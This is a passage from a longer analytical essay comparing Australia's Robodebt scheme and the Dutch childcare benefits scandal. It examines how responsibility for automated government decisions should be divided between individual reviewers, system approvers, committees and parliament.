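Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The cabinet had approved it as a system, and software did most of the work officials had once done by hand. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. Software helped choose which families to check, but officials made the decisions.

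### How Robodebt calculated a debt

In Australia, a person's income support for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office often knows only what an employer paid them over a whole year. Robodebt's software compared the fortnightly and annual records and asked people to explain any difference online. According to the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the software spread the income evenly over the fortnights in the period if a person did not reply or confirmed the employer's figure. If the average was too high for the benefit paid, the department demanded money back.

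Suppose a student works for 13 fortnights, earns A$26,000 and claims no benefits. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight of study | Her actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
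| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging turns a correct claim into a debt of A$5,200, or A$5,720 if the scheme added a 10% penalty. The student could trigger the debt by truthfully confirming online that she had earned A$26,000 that year. The software would then average that amount, which nobody had warned her about.

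Like Michigan's averaging of quarterly wages, this method gives wrong results for people who work only part of the period. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, points out that averaging is especially likely to be inaccurate for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

### The checks that disappeared

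The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Its officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An official read each file and contacted the person. If that did not settle the matter, the official required the employer to provide more detailed payment records.

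Robodebt required recipients to find evidence of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their former employers had closed. The department also left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officials had previously reviewed in a year. Even at one hour per file, reviewing all 866,857 the old way would have taken one official about 578 years, at the invented agency's 1,500 hours a year. The expected savings depended on not paying for that work.

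The department had reason to expect many people would not respond. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% had made contact, and some letters went to addresses people had left years before. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Averaging was already in use before the software made it fast. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the program that relied on the same employer figures when people did not reply. The online system added new faults, such as deleting income that people had declared and counting earnings twice when an employer's name did not match. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described the automation as a rigid set of business rules. People had chosen the rule that caused most of the harm, and the software applied it to far more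 files than officials could have handled.

### Who approved Robodebt

Officials at Human Services proposed Robodebt in late 2014, when the government wanted to cut spending and recover debts. In-house lawyers at Social Services, the separate department responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time. Social Services did repeatedly raise the need for new legislation in January and February 2015.

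On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed a brief that authorised officials to develop the proposal. The brief recorded Social Services' view that the scheme would need legislative change. That legal problem was still unsolved when Morrison signed, and the two departments were supposed to work on the solution together.

By 3 March the paperwork no longer mentioned the problem. The draft cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary, did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that officials would assess income in the same way as before. The Expenditure Review Committee, the cabinet committee that approves spending, accepted the proposal on 25 March, 33 days after Morrison signed the brief. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it was one of 51 budget proposals from the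 social services portfolio.

The planned number of reviews was still 866,857, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed officials had dropped averaging. Ministers on the committee could have asked how the department would review so many cases, but the document they were given offered little reason to suspect that it would use averaging.

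### Four years of warnings

The errors became public soon after the full launch in September 2016. Newspapers reported on people who first learned of a debt from a debt collector, and on a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services then obtained new in-house advice that officials could use averaged income "as a last resort". The advice cited no statute or court decision.

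When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion. They said Human Services had since changed the proposal to let people correct the figures, although the proposal had always included that opportunity. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

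Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some recipients' debts on appeal because income averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases and did not challenge the decisions, but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily discover that it had already rejected debts based on averaging.

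Social Services also asked a law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice in 2018. In a draft that August, the firm advised that the law did not permit averaging. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Human Services recalculated the recipient's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging.

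The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying solely on averaging that November, five years after its own lawyers had first raised the problem.

### Full repayment for a small shortfall

The Dutch scandal began with a harsh rule about proof. The Netherlands paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority's benefits office considered them entitled to nothing for that year.

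Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent must pay the remaining €2,000. She can prove only €11,500 of the total cost. The two readings of the law would produce very different debts:

*proportional reading: €10,000 × (500 ÷ 12,000) = €417*

*all-or-nothing reading: €10,000*

The strict reading makes the debt 24 times as large. Parents who were short of money were the most likely to have missed a payment, so the largest demands could fall on those least able to meet them. For years the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, agreed that the law required the strict reading. In October 2019 it reversed its position and allowed the office to award benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved.

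Joop's Dutch opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* describes objecting to these demands as almost pointless. This is a campaigner's view, but it fits the legal position before 2019, when an official who thought a demand unfair had little authority to reduce it and a judge would probably have upheld the demand.

### How officials chose the families

From 2013 the benefits office used a risk classification model to choose some applications for closer checks. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The official received the file but no explanation of why the model had selected it.

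An official therefore reviewed the scored file before deciding the parent's case, but the score may have influenced how they read it. An official who knows only that a file is high-risk has a reason to look for something wrong, and under the all-or-nothing rule a missing receipt was enough for the parent to lose the whole benefit.

The tax authority also investigated people in groups. In 2013 it set up a team called CAF to pursue childminding agencies and other intermediaries that it suspected of organising fraud. In the CAF 11 case, the benefits office stopped payments to about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency, then demanded evidence from each family. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of these families in 2017, and a government advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner found institutional bias in the case in 2019.

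Software had a limited part in these events. The model affected who faced a check, and its use of nationality made that selection discriminatory. Parents it never flagged could have equally incomplete receipts without anyone asking for them. But the model did not refuse benefits or create the all-or-nothing rule, and suspicion of a childminding agency, not a risk score, put the CAF 11 families under investigation.

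The Dutch tax authority also had an internal warning. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo advising that the benefits office had acted wrongly in the CAF 11 case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. She is now the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for compensating the parents.

### Consequences for people and institutions

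| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Public criticism, but no resignation over the scheme and no finding of corruption | A state secretary resigned in 2019 and the whole cabinet in 2021 |
| Officials who designed or ran the scheme | Twelve broke the public service code, and two engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to official investigations | Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation |
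| Front-line staff | None was among the six people investigated for corruption | Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation |
| Agency | Lost its status as a separate department soon after the scheme ended | Two data protection fines, totalling €6.45 million |
| State | Refunds, cancelled debts and two class action settlements | At least €30,000 for each of more than 43,000 parents |

#### Ministers

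Menno Snel, the Dutch state secretary in charge of the tax authority, resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in December 2019. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") a year later, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte's party won the election that March, and he returned with a new cabinet in January 2022. The ministers accepted collective responsibility by resigning together, but this did not establish what each of them had known or approved.

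A wider parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), in February 2024. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government, and warned that such a scandal could happen again. The inquiry was right to include parliament and the courts, since parliament had passed the law and judges had upheld the strict reading of it. But a member of parliament who voted for a harsh rule in good faith faces only embarrassment from such a finding.

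Australia had no comparable resignation. The Australian Government's *Government Response* to the Royal Commission notes that one government introduced the scheme, the next expanded it and a third defended it, all from the same side of politics. According to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the Royal Commission rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

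The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) went further, saying the findings cleared him of misleading the cabinet and showed that his evidence was not untrue. The Royal Commission had accepted that officials used averaging before Robodebt, though in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Whether or not his evidence was true, the finding that he was not corrupt does not establish that he checked what happened to a legal warning in a brief he had signed.

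#### Officials

The Australian Public Service Commission finished its investigation in September 2024. It found that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total. They included two former heads of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Those still employed received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but the commission could not penalise those who had left.

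In a sealed chapter of its July 2023 report, the Robodebt Royal Commission referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes the agency's reasons, including the small chance of finding significant new evidence and the unfairness of investigating people repeatedly.

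After complaints, the Inspector, who oversees the commission, examined that decision and found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, then reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that the commission should investigate all of them. A deputy commissioner took evidence from more than 40 witnesses.

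The commission published its report on 11 March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

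The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption body can compel people to answer questions that might incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot then use those answers against them. Compelling answers therefore gave the public a fuller account of who had done what, but reduced the chance of punishing anyone for it.

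In May 2020, the Dutch finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors over possible discrimination and unlawful demands for money. In January 2021, the prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. They had found no sign that individual officials had committed these offences, and under Dutch law they could not prosecute the tax authority because it is part of the state.

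Neither country put the main blame on front-line staff, which seems fair. In Australia, compliance officers worked with a faulty system and had instructions to send callers back to the website. Dutch officials had more direct power over families, but they were applying a rule that the country's highest administrative court had approved.

#### Agencies and public money

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In April 2022 the regulator fined it another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist that had listed more than 270,000 people. The finance ministry paid both fines, so the money stayed within the state. Together, they came to about 0.5% of the total minimum compensation owed to parents.

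Australia repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The scheme affected more people than were repaid, because many had not yet paid. TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* reports the government's figure of 433,000. In 2020 the government settled a class action for another A$112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission revealed what officials had known, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

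Compensation has been much slower in the Netherlands. About 69,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government recognised over 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). By February 2026 every parent had received a decision on the basic payment, but some had lost a home or a job and sought more compensation. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that 3,300 of about 19,000 claims for additional damage had led to compensation by March. One committee had a queue of about 9,000 parents that would have taken another 15 years to clear, so the government asked those parents to use a faster route.

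Courts have struggled to make the benefits office decide sooner. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* describes a Council of State ruling of 3 June 2026, which found that decisions on parents' actual losses had stalled completely. The Council stopped imposing financial penalties for delay because they had not sped up decisions. A lower court refused to follow the ruling and still orders the office to pay €50 a day, up to €15,000, reasoning that parents otherwise have no way to enforce a judgment.

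The penalty partly compensates parents who have waited too long, but the office may not have the staff to work faster. In September 2026 Palmen warned parliament that the government could miss its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, the foundation that most parents choose was completing about 300 cases a month but needed to complete at least 675.

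### Would individual review have stopped Robodebt?

Nobody can rerun either scheme with a different form of approval, so any answer is an inference from what went wrong.

Proper review of each debt would probably have prevented most of Robodebt's false demands. Under the old procedure, an official would have asked the student's employer when she worked, and the answer would have cleared her. The same evidence would have reduced the legal problem, because the Solicitor-General objected to relying on averages alone, and a debt checked against payslips would have been based on what the person actually earned.

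A token approval would have achieved very little, because an official who saw only "declared A$0, average A$1,000" could have confirmed the arithmetic and signed. The manual version of 2015 supports this inference, since staff were involved but the program still relied on employers' figures when people did not reply. For approval to make a difference, the department would have had to give officials the time and authority to reject averaging, but this would have removed much of the saving that made the scheme attractive.

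A sound approval process for the system would have caught the fault with less effort. The legal advice already existed and only had to reach the cabinet committee. The department could also have tested averaging on files its officials had reviewed in earlier years, for which they had often obtained detailed pay records. A few hundred of those files would have shown how often an average differed from a person's actual fortnightly earnings. Because those cases had unusually large discrepancies, the test could not have given an exact error rate for everyone, but it could have shown that the method was unsafe.

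The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation to be lawful, include any legal advice on that question, and record whether the government's own solicitor agrees with it. It also recommended that officials finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why they decided not to. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers that the government has since made the necessary improvements to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

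These rules would make it harder to lose a warning between one document and the next. They would help less if an official described the proposal falsely, because the lawyers might then approve a scheme that nobody intended to run. The approver should therefore be able to question whoever raised the original objection directly.

Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such harm. One plausible cause is the pressure to find savings. The reforms also have gaps. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, warned on 5 November 2026 of a repeat of Robodebt and called for compulsory audits and an independent regulator. The government had still not given a date for its draft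 framework on automated decisions.

### Would system approval have protected the Dutch families?

A careful reviewer should have caught the Dutch risk model's use of nationality before approving it. A data protection lawyer could have questioned it, and comparing results across groups could have shown whether the model sent more non-Dutch applicants to officials without good reason. The approver could also have required the system to show officials why it had selected a file. These safeguards would have made the selection fairer, but families with a missing receipt would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

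Approval might have failed to stop that rule. A lawyer who checked it in 2013 could honestly have reported that the Council of State supported it. An approver who looked beyond legality and asked how much families would repay for each euro they could not prove would have seen demands for €10,000 over shortfalls of €500. The proper response would have been to take those figures to the minister and parliament. They might not have acted, because politicians were demanding a tougher approach to benefit fraud that year.

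Better individual decisions could have helped as well. Human officials decided these cases, but many had no real power to reach a different result, so their involvement was not meaningful review. In the CAF 11 case, the office stopped payments before examining each family's evidence. An official with the authority to keep paying until there was evidence against a particular parent could have spared many of those families.

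The approval would also have had to cover more than the software. CAF investigated groups because of suspicions about childminding agencies, so even if a senior official had examined the risk model thoroughly, removed nationality from it and approved it, the office could still have stopped payments to all 300 families.

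## What each signature makes a person answerable for

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved so many offices that investigators took years to establish who had done what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem of many hands before Bovens did. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole organisation, distorts the idea of responsibility.

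Thompson instead holds a person responsible for an outcome if their action or failure to act helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, adds that the people responsible are easier to find if investigators describe the outcome precisely. Nobody at the invented agency caused all 19,000 wrongful stops alone, but one person accepted the travel data without asking which journeys it missed, and another confirmed the stop for the woman from Belfast without phoning her.

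### The argument for holding the approver to account

The argument for system-level approval has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can fairly answer only for what they could have known about and controlled.
2. When there are many decisions, an official who reviews individual cases can neither see nor correct a systematic error.
3. The person who approved the system could have done both.
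4. That person should therefore answer for the error.

It is fair to limit blame to what people could have known, as long as that includes what they chose not to find out. Otherwise, approvers could avoid blame by never asking for an error rate. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be to blame without having foreseen the exact mistake, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The approver of the travel data might never have thought of Dublin, but any competent official would expect travel records to have gaps.

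Thompson is also sceptical of officials who say they had no choice, since they usually mean that they disliked the alternatives. The Finnish officials who approved the vehicle tax procedure a week before the deadline could have stopped it by refusing. They are answerable for choosing to approve it, but they would be answerable for more if they had designed it.

Some writers would drop the requirement of knowledge altogether. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that the people who configure AI agents should bear all the responsibility for them under strict liability, which requires payment for harm without proof of fault. This would stop a company from blaming its software's supposed reasoning. Strict liability also works well for refunds, because a family should get its money back even if nobody was careless, but it is a poor basis for disciplining an official who took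 every sensible precaution.

### What reviewers and approvers could have known

Officials who review individual decisions can sometimes see a systematic error. Suppose 1,000 of the invented agency's wrongful stops affect people who returned through Dublin. If five officials reviewed all 28,000 proposed stops, each would see about 200 of these cases a year, about four a week. An official who phoned those claimants would soon notice the pattern. If 167 officials reviewed all 1,000,000 claims, each would see only about six such cases a year. A large caseload gives a reviewer more chances to notice a shared fault but less time to investigate it.

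Missing evidence is a bigger obstacle for a reviewer than the number of files. A reviewer with only ten files could still miss the fault if none of them mentioned Dublin. Reviewers usually cannot correct the data or the rule, though they can report a suspicion. Thompson places most responsibility on those who design an institution but some on low-level officials, according to *Restoring Responsibility*, a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He would judge these officials by what an average bureaucrat could have achieved in the circumstances. By that standard, an official who noticed the pattern and told nobody would bear some responsibility.

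The weakest premise is that the approver could have found and corrected the error, but it holds at the invented agency. If the approver had asked staff to investigate 50 proposed stops before launch, the work would have taken 12.5 hours at 15 minutes each. About 34 of the stops would have been wrong, and even staff who recognised only 44% of those errors would have found about 15.

Other approvers have less chance to learn about a system's defects or fix them. The ministers who approved Robodebt received a proposal that did not mention averaging. An approver may also lack the power to change a statute or a supplier's model, although they can usually refuse to use the system. Thompson notes that people who know about an organisation's defects often lack the power to fix them, and that those with the power may not know about the defects, though they usually should. A public body can give an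 approver both knowledge and power by providing test results, direct access to anyone who objected, and authority to say no.

An approver who accepted a 2% error rate answers for that rate, for how the errors fall on different groups, and for whether people can get them corrected. The approver does not answer for a reviewer who ignored a boarding pass in the file. But accepting 20,000 errors means accepting that some families will suffer them, so the approver owes an explanation to any of those families who ask why the agency took that risk.

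### Moral crumple zones

Blame often falls instead on the official closest to the harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a technological system they had little control over, which protects the system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing water. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored problems with the filters that clogged that night. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish's point is that the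 public account concentrated on their mistakes and neglected the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

Green describes a similar case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible because they chose to put it into use.

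A signature on each decision makes this kind of blame easy, because it links a junior official to every mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that freezes customers' accounts. That leaves 90 seconds for each in a working day of seven and a half hours. The paper argues that legal accountability stays with the organisation, and that the approvals are evidence that its oversight has failed. That seems right for wrongful freezes that nobody could have spotted in 90 seconds. But the reviewer should still have to answer for approving a freeze if the customer's explanation was at the top of the file.

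*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) offers a useful test of whether someone is in a suitable position to answer for an outcome. They need both discretion over it and a reason to fear punishment. People in a moral crumple zone have reason to fear punishment but lack discretion. A senior approver fails the test in the opposite way if they have wide discretion but know that nobody will ever ask about the approval.

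### Five kinds of failure

Reviewers and approvers assert different things when they sign, so who should answer depends on what went wrong.

| Failure | Who could have known | Who could have acted | What the reviewer asserted | What the approver asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misjudged single case | The reviewer, if the file or a phone call would have revealed it | The reviewer | This result is right for this person | Mistakes of this kind will stay within the accepted rate |
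| An unlawful rule | Lawyers, and an approver who consulted them | The approver, or parliament if the law needs changing | The rule gives this result on these facts | The rule is lawful |
| Bad source data | Whoever supplied or tested the data; a reviewer with other evidence | The approver for everyone, the reviewer for one person | The evidence in this case is good enough | The data is good enough for this class of decisions |
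| Drift after approval | Whoever monitors the results | The monitor, if they can stop the system | This result is right, whatever the trend | The system was acceptable on the day of signing, and someone would watch it |
| Use beyond the approved purpose | Whoever extended the use | The same person, or an approver who learned of it | This output supports this new decision | Nothing about the new use |

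A reviewer's signature is most useful when the system misjudges a single case. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study based on interviews in the British public sector, one participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. She read the summary and found it completely different from the assessment. If she hadn't read it, her client might not have received the right care plan. This is a second-hand account of one near miss, but no test before launch could have checked that client's summary.

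When the rule itself is unlawful, the reviewer has the best excuse. A reviewer who applied Robodebt's averaging had no authority to decide whether it was legal. That excuse is weaker if the reviewer had been told about successful appeals against the same rule. An approver who never asked for legal advice cannot use ignorance of it as an excuse. If another official hid the advice and deceived the approver, that official should be held responsible before the approver.

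Responsibility for bad data is more evenly shared. The person who approved the travel records should have tested them on people who cross the Irish border. A reviewer who received the woman's boarding pass and still stopped her payment made a separate mistake, and each remains responsible for their own.

If the data changes after launch and wrongful stops double, the approver can truthfully say that the original test was sound. But if the approval did not assign anyone to watch the results, the approver would still have to explain why nobody was doing so. If the system is put to a new use, responsibility moves to whoever arranged it, such as a housing manager who starts using the scores to choose tenants for inspection.

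### Green's two-stage approval

Green wants to shift the debate about blame to the decision to adopt an algorithm. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify that choice in writing and obtain public approval before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

The agency must answer two questions in its written justification. It must first show that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate they were. For the rest, he considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Software may decide mainly or entirely alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgment. If it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgment, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people should decide without the algorithm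 unless tests show that it improves their decisions. The invented agency's system would probably not meet these conditions for using an algorithm, because it is wrong in 68% of its stops and deciding whether someone has emigrated can take judgment.

The agency must also show that any human oversight works. Green suggests testing the algorithm first with ordinary people in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how officials respond to the algorithm. At the time of writing, Green had found no policy that required such tests before launch. A Canadian deputy head could use the results to judge the officials' checks before approving a system.

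The public or an elected body then reviews the report. Green's local model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. It requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it in public before accepting or rejecting it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them. That is a weaker check than a council vote, because the agency can go ahead after answering its critics.

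Elected politicians can also approve bad systems, as the Australian cabinet did with Robodebt. Publishing the proposal might have helped there, because welfare lawyers could have spotted the income averaging if the proposal had described it honestly. Publication would have helped less in the Netherlands, where the harsh rule was already public.

Green thinks reviewers should bear some blame, but he would adjust their accountability according to whether the agency should have used the algorithm at all and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to oversee it. He argues that even perfect reviewers would not excuse leaders who adopt an unjust system. They might make such a system harder to challenge, because the agency could point to how few errors got through.

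### Approvers who have left

The person who approved a system may have left by the time its harm appears, and may then be impossible to discipline, as former Robodebt officials were. Holding their successor responsible seems to punish one person for another's choice. If neither is held responsible, a signature on the system protects claimants less than a signature on each decision, because the person who signed a decision may still work at the agency.

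Thompson (2014) replies in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that, after a failure, an organisation should name overseers to monitor its structure and either change it or recommend changes. If it fails again, everyone knows who should have acted. A successor with that duty answers for keeping the system running, and the predecessor still answers for starting it. An approval that expires every year makes this division clear, because the successor has to sign or refuse in their own name within a year.

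Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because people usually learn how an organisation works by being close to it. He describes the American agency that regulated offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, which had to promote drilling as well as police it. The government later split the agency into three. Canada's assistant deputy ministers are in a similar position when they run a program and also assess the risks of its software. Thompson admits that his solution to the problem of many hands involves even more people, though each has a more precise job.

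### Committees without an author

A committee's approval may not depend on any one member's vote. Suppose all seven members vote for a system that needed only four votes. Each can truthfully say that it would have passed without them. If that excused one member, it would excuse all seven, and nobody would be answerable for the approval.

Thompson closes this gap by asking whether a person's action would have been necessary without the other actions that were enough to produce the result. If three of the seven votes are removed, each of the remaining four becomes necessary. This is true whichever three are removed, so every member who voted yes shares responsibility.

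Minutes that record dissent make it possible to hold committee members answerable for their own votes. A statistician who voted no because the test sample was too small should not answer for the approval, and the others cannot claim that nobody warned them. But members may start to record doubts just to protect themselves. A committee can discourage this by requiring dissenters to state what evidence would change their minds, and by having a named chair or system owner respond in writing before launch.

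### A statistic instead of reasons

The hardest objection is that the woman from Belfast cannot learn from an accuracy rate why her benefit stopped, and the rate contains nothing about her case that she could dispute. A better approver would not help, because no one can consider her case while approving a million decisions in advance.

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, explains why better statistics would not meet the objection. People want to regulate algorithms because of three kinds of concern: instrumental concerns about consequences such as error and bias, dignitary concerns about respect for the person as a free individual, and justificatory concerns about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. Audits and testing deal mainly with the instrumental concerns. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the other two. In Kaminski's example, a human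 can recognise that it matters if a speeding driver is on the way to hospital, but a machine might not.

She therefore proposes combining individual rights with oversight of the whole system, and reads the GDPR as an attempt to do this. The two can support each other. If journalists or campaigners collect enough individual explanations, they can expose a fault that no single claimant could prove. The two can also conflict, as when an agency must choose between hiring people to hear appeals and people to test the software.

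System-level approval can meet the objection only if the agency tells the woman that it relied on a departure in March with no recorded return, and lets her put her case to someone who can restore the payment. That person must also be able to question the travel data, or the appeal will repeat the original mistake. Decision-level approval doesn't automatically meet the objection either, because an official who signs her file in 90 seconds without writing anything down has given her no reasons.

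Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) argue in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that human involvement lets people contest decisions and helps the organisation take responsibility for them. A right to human involvement does not ensure that the involvement is meaningful, so the organisation should use its data protection impact assessments to test whether it is, before launch and throughout the system's life.

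### The claimant, the court and parliament

A signature is useful to the woman from Belfast if it leads her to somebody who can change the result. A reviewer's signature may not. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR gives people no right to know about or contact the human whose involvement kept a decision from being fully automated. The name on a Finnish deployment decision is public, but a company charged a fee cannot appeal against the deployment decision.

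A court asks whether someone with the legal power used it properly. A supervisor's dated approval of a US tax penalty can satisfy the judge even if the taxpayer learns nothing from it. Approval of a system can also fail in court. The cabinet's acceptance of Robodebt did not make income averaging lawful. Judges also need to know what happened at the time. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* warns that an AI agent constructs its account of its own behaviour afterwards, and recommends relying on records made by the surrounding computer system as events occur.

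Parliament needs to know who chose the rule, what error rate they accepted and who was supposed to notice when things went wrong. Having 28,000 signatures on individual files does little to help with that. Individual remedies can even hide this information, as the Australian tribunal's unpublished decisions on averaging did.

Approval by a named official gives parliament someone to question, though a minister can cut the questioning short by accepting full responsibility. Thompson observes that leaders who do this typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for others who contributed often ends there. He is equally critical of inquiries that name nobody, such as the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals and wrote of a "failure of imagination". Thompson argues that even if no one is to be punished, anyone trying to prevent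 another failure needs to know who failed to share which information in order to tell which jobs to redesign.
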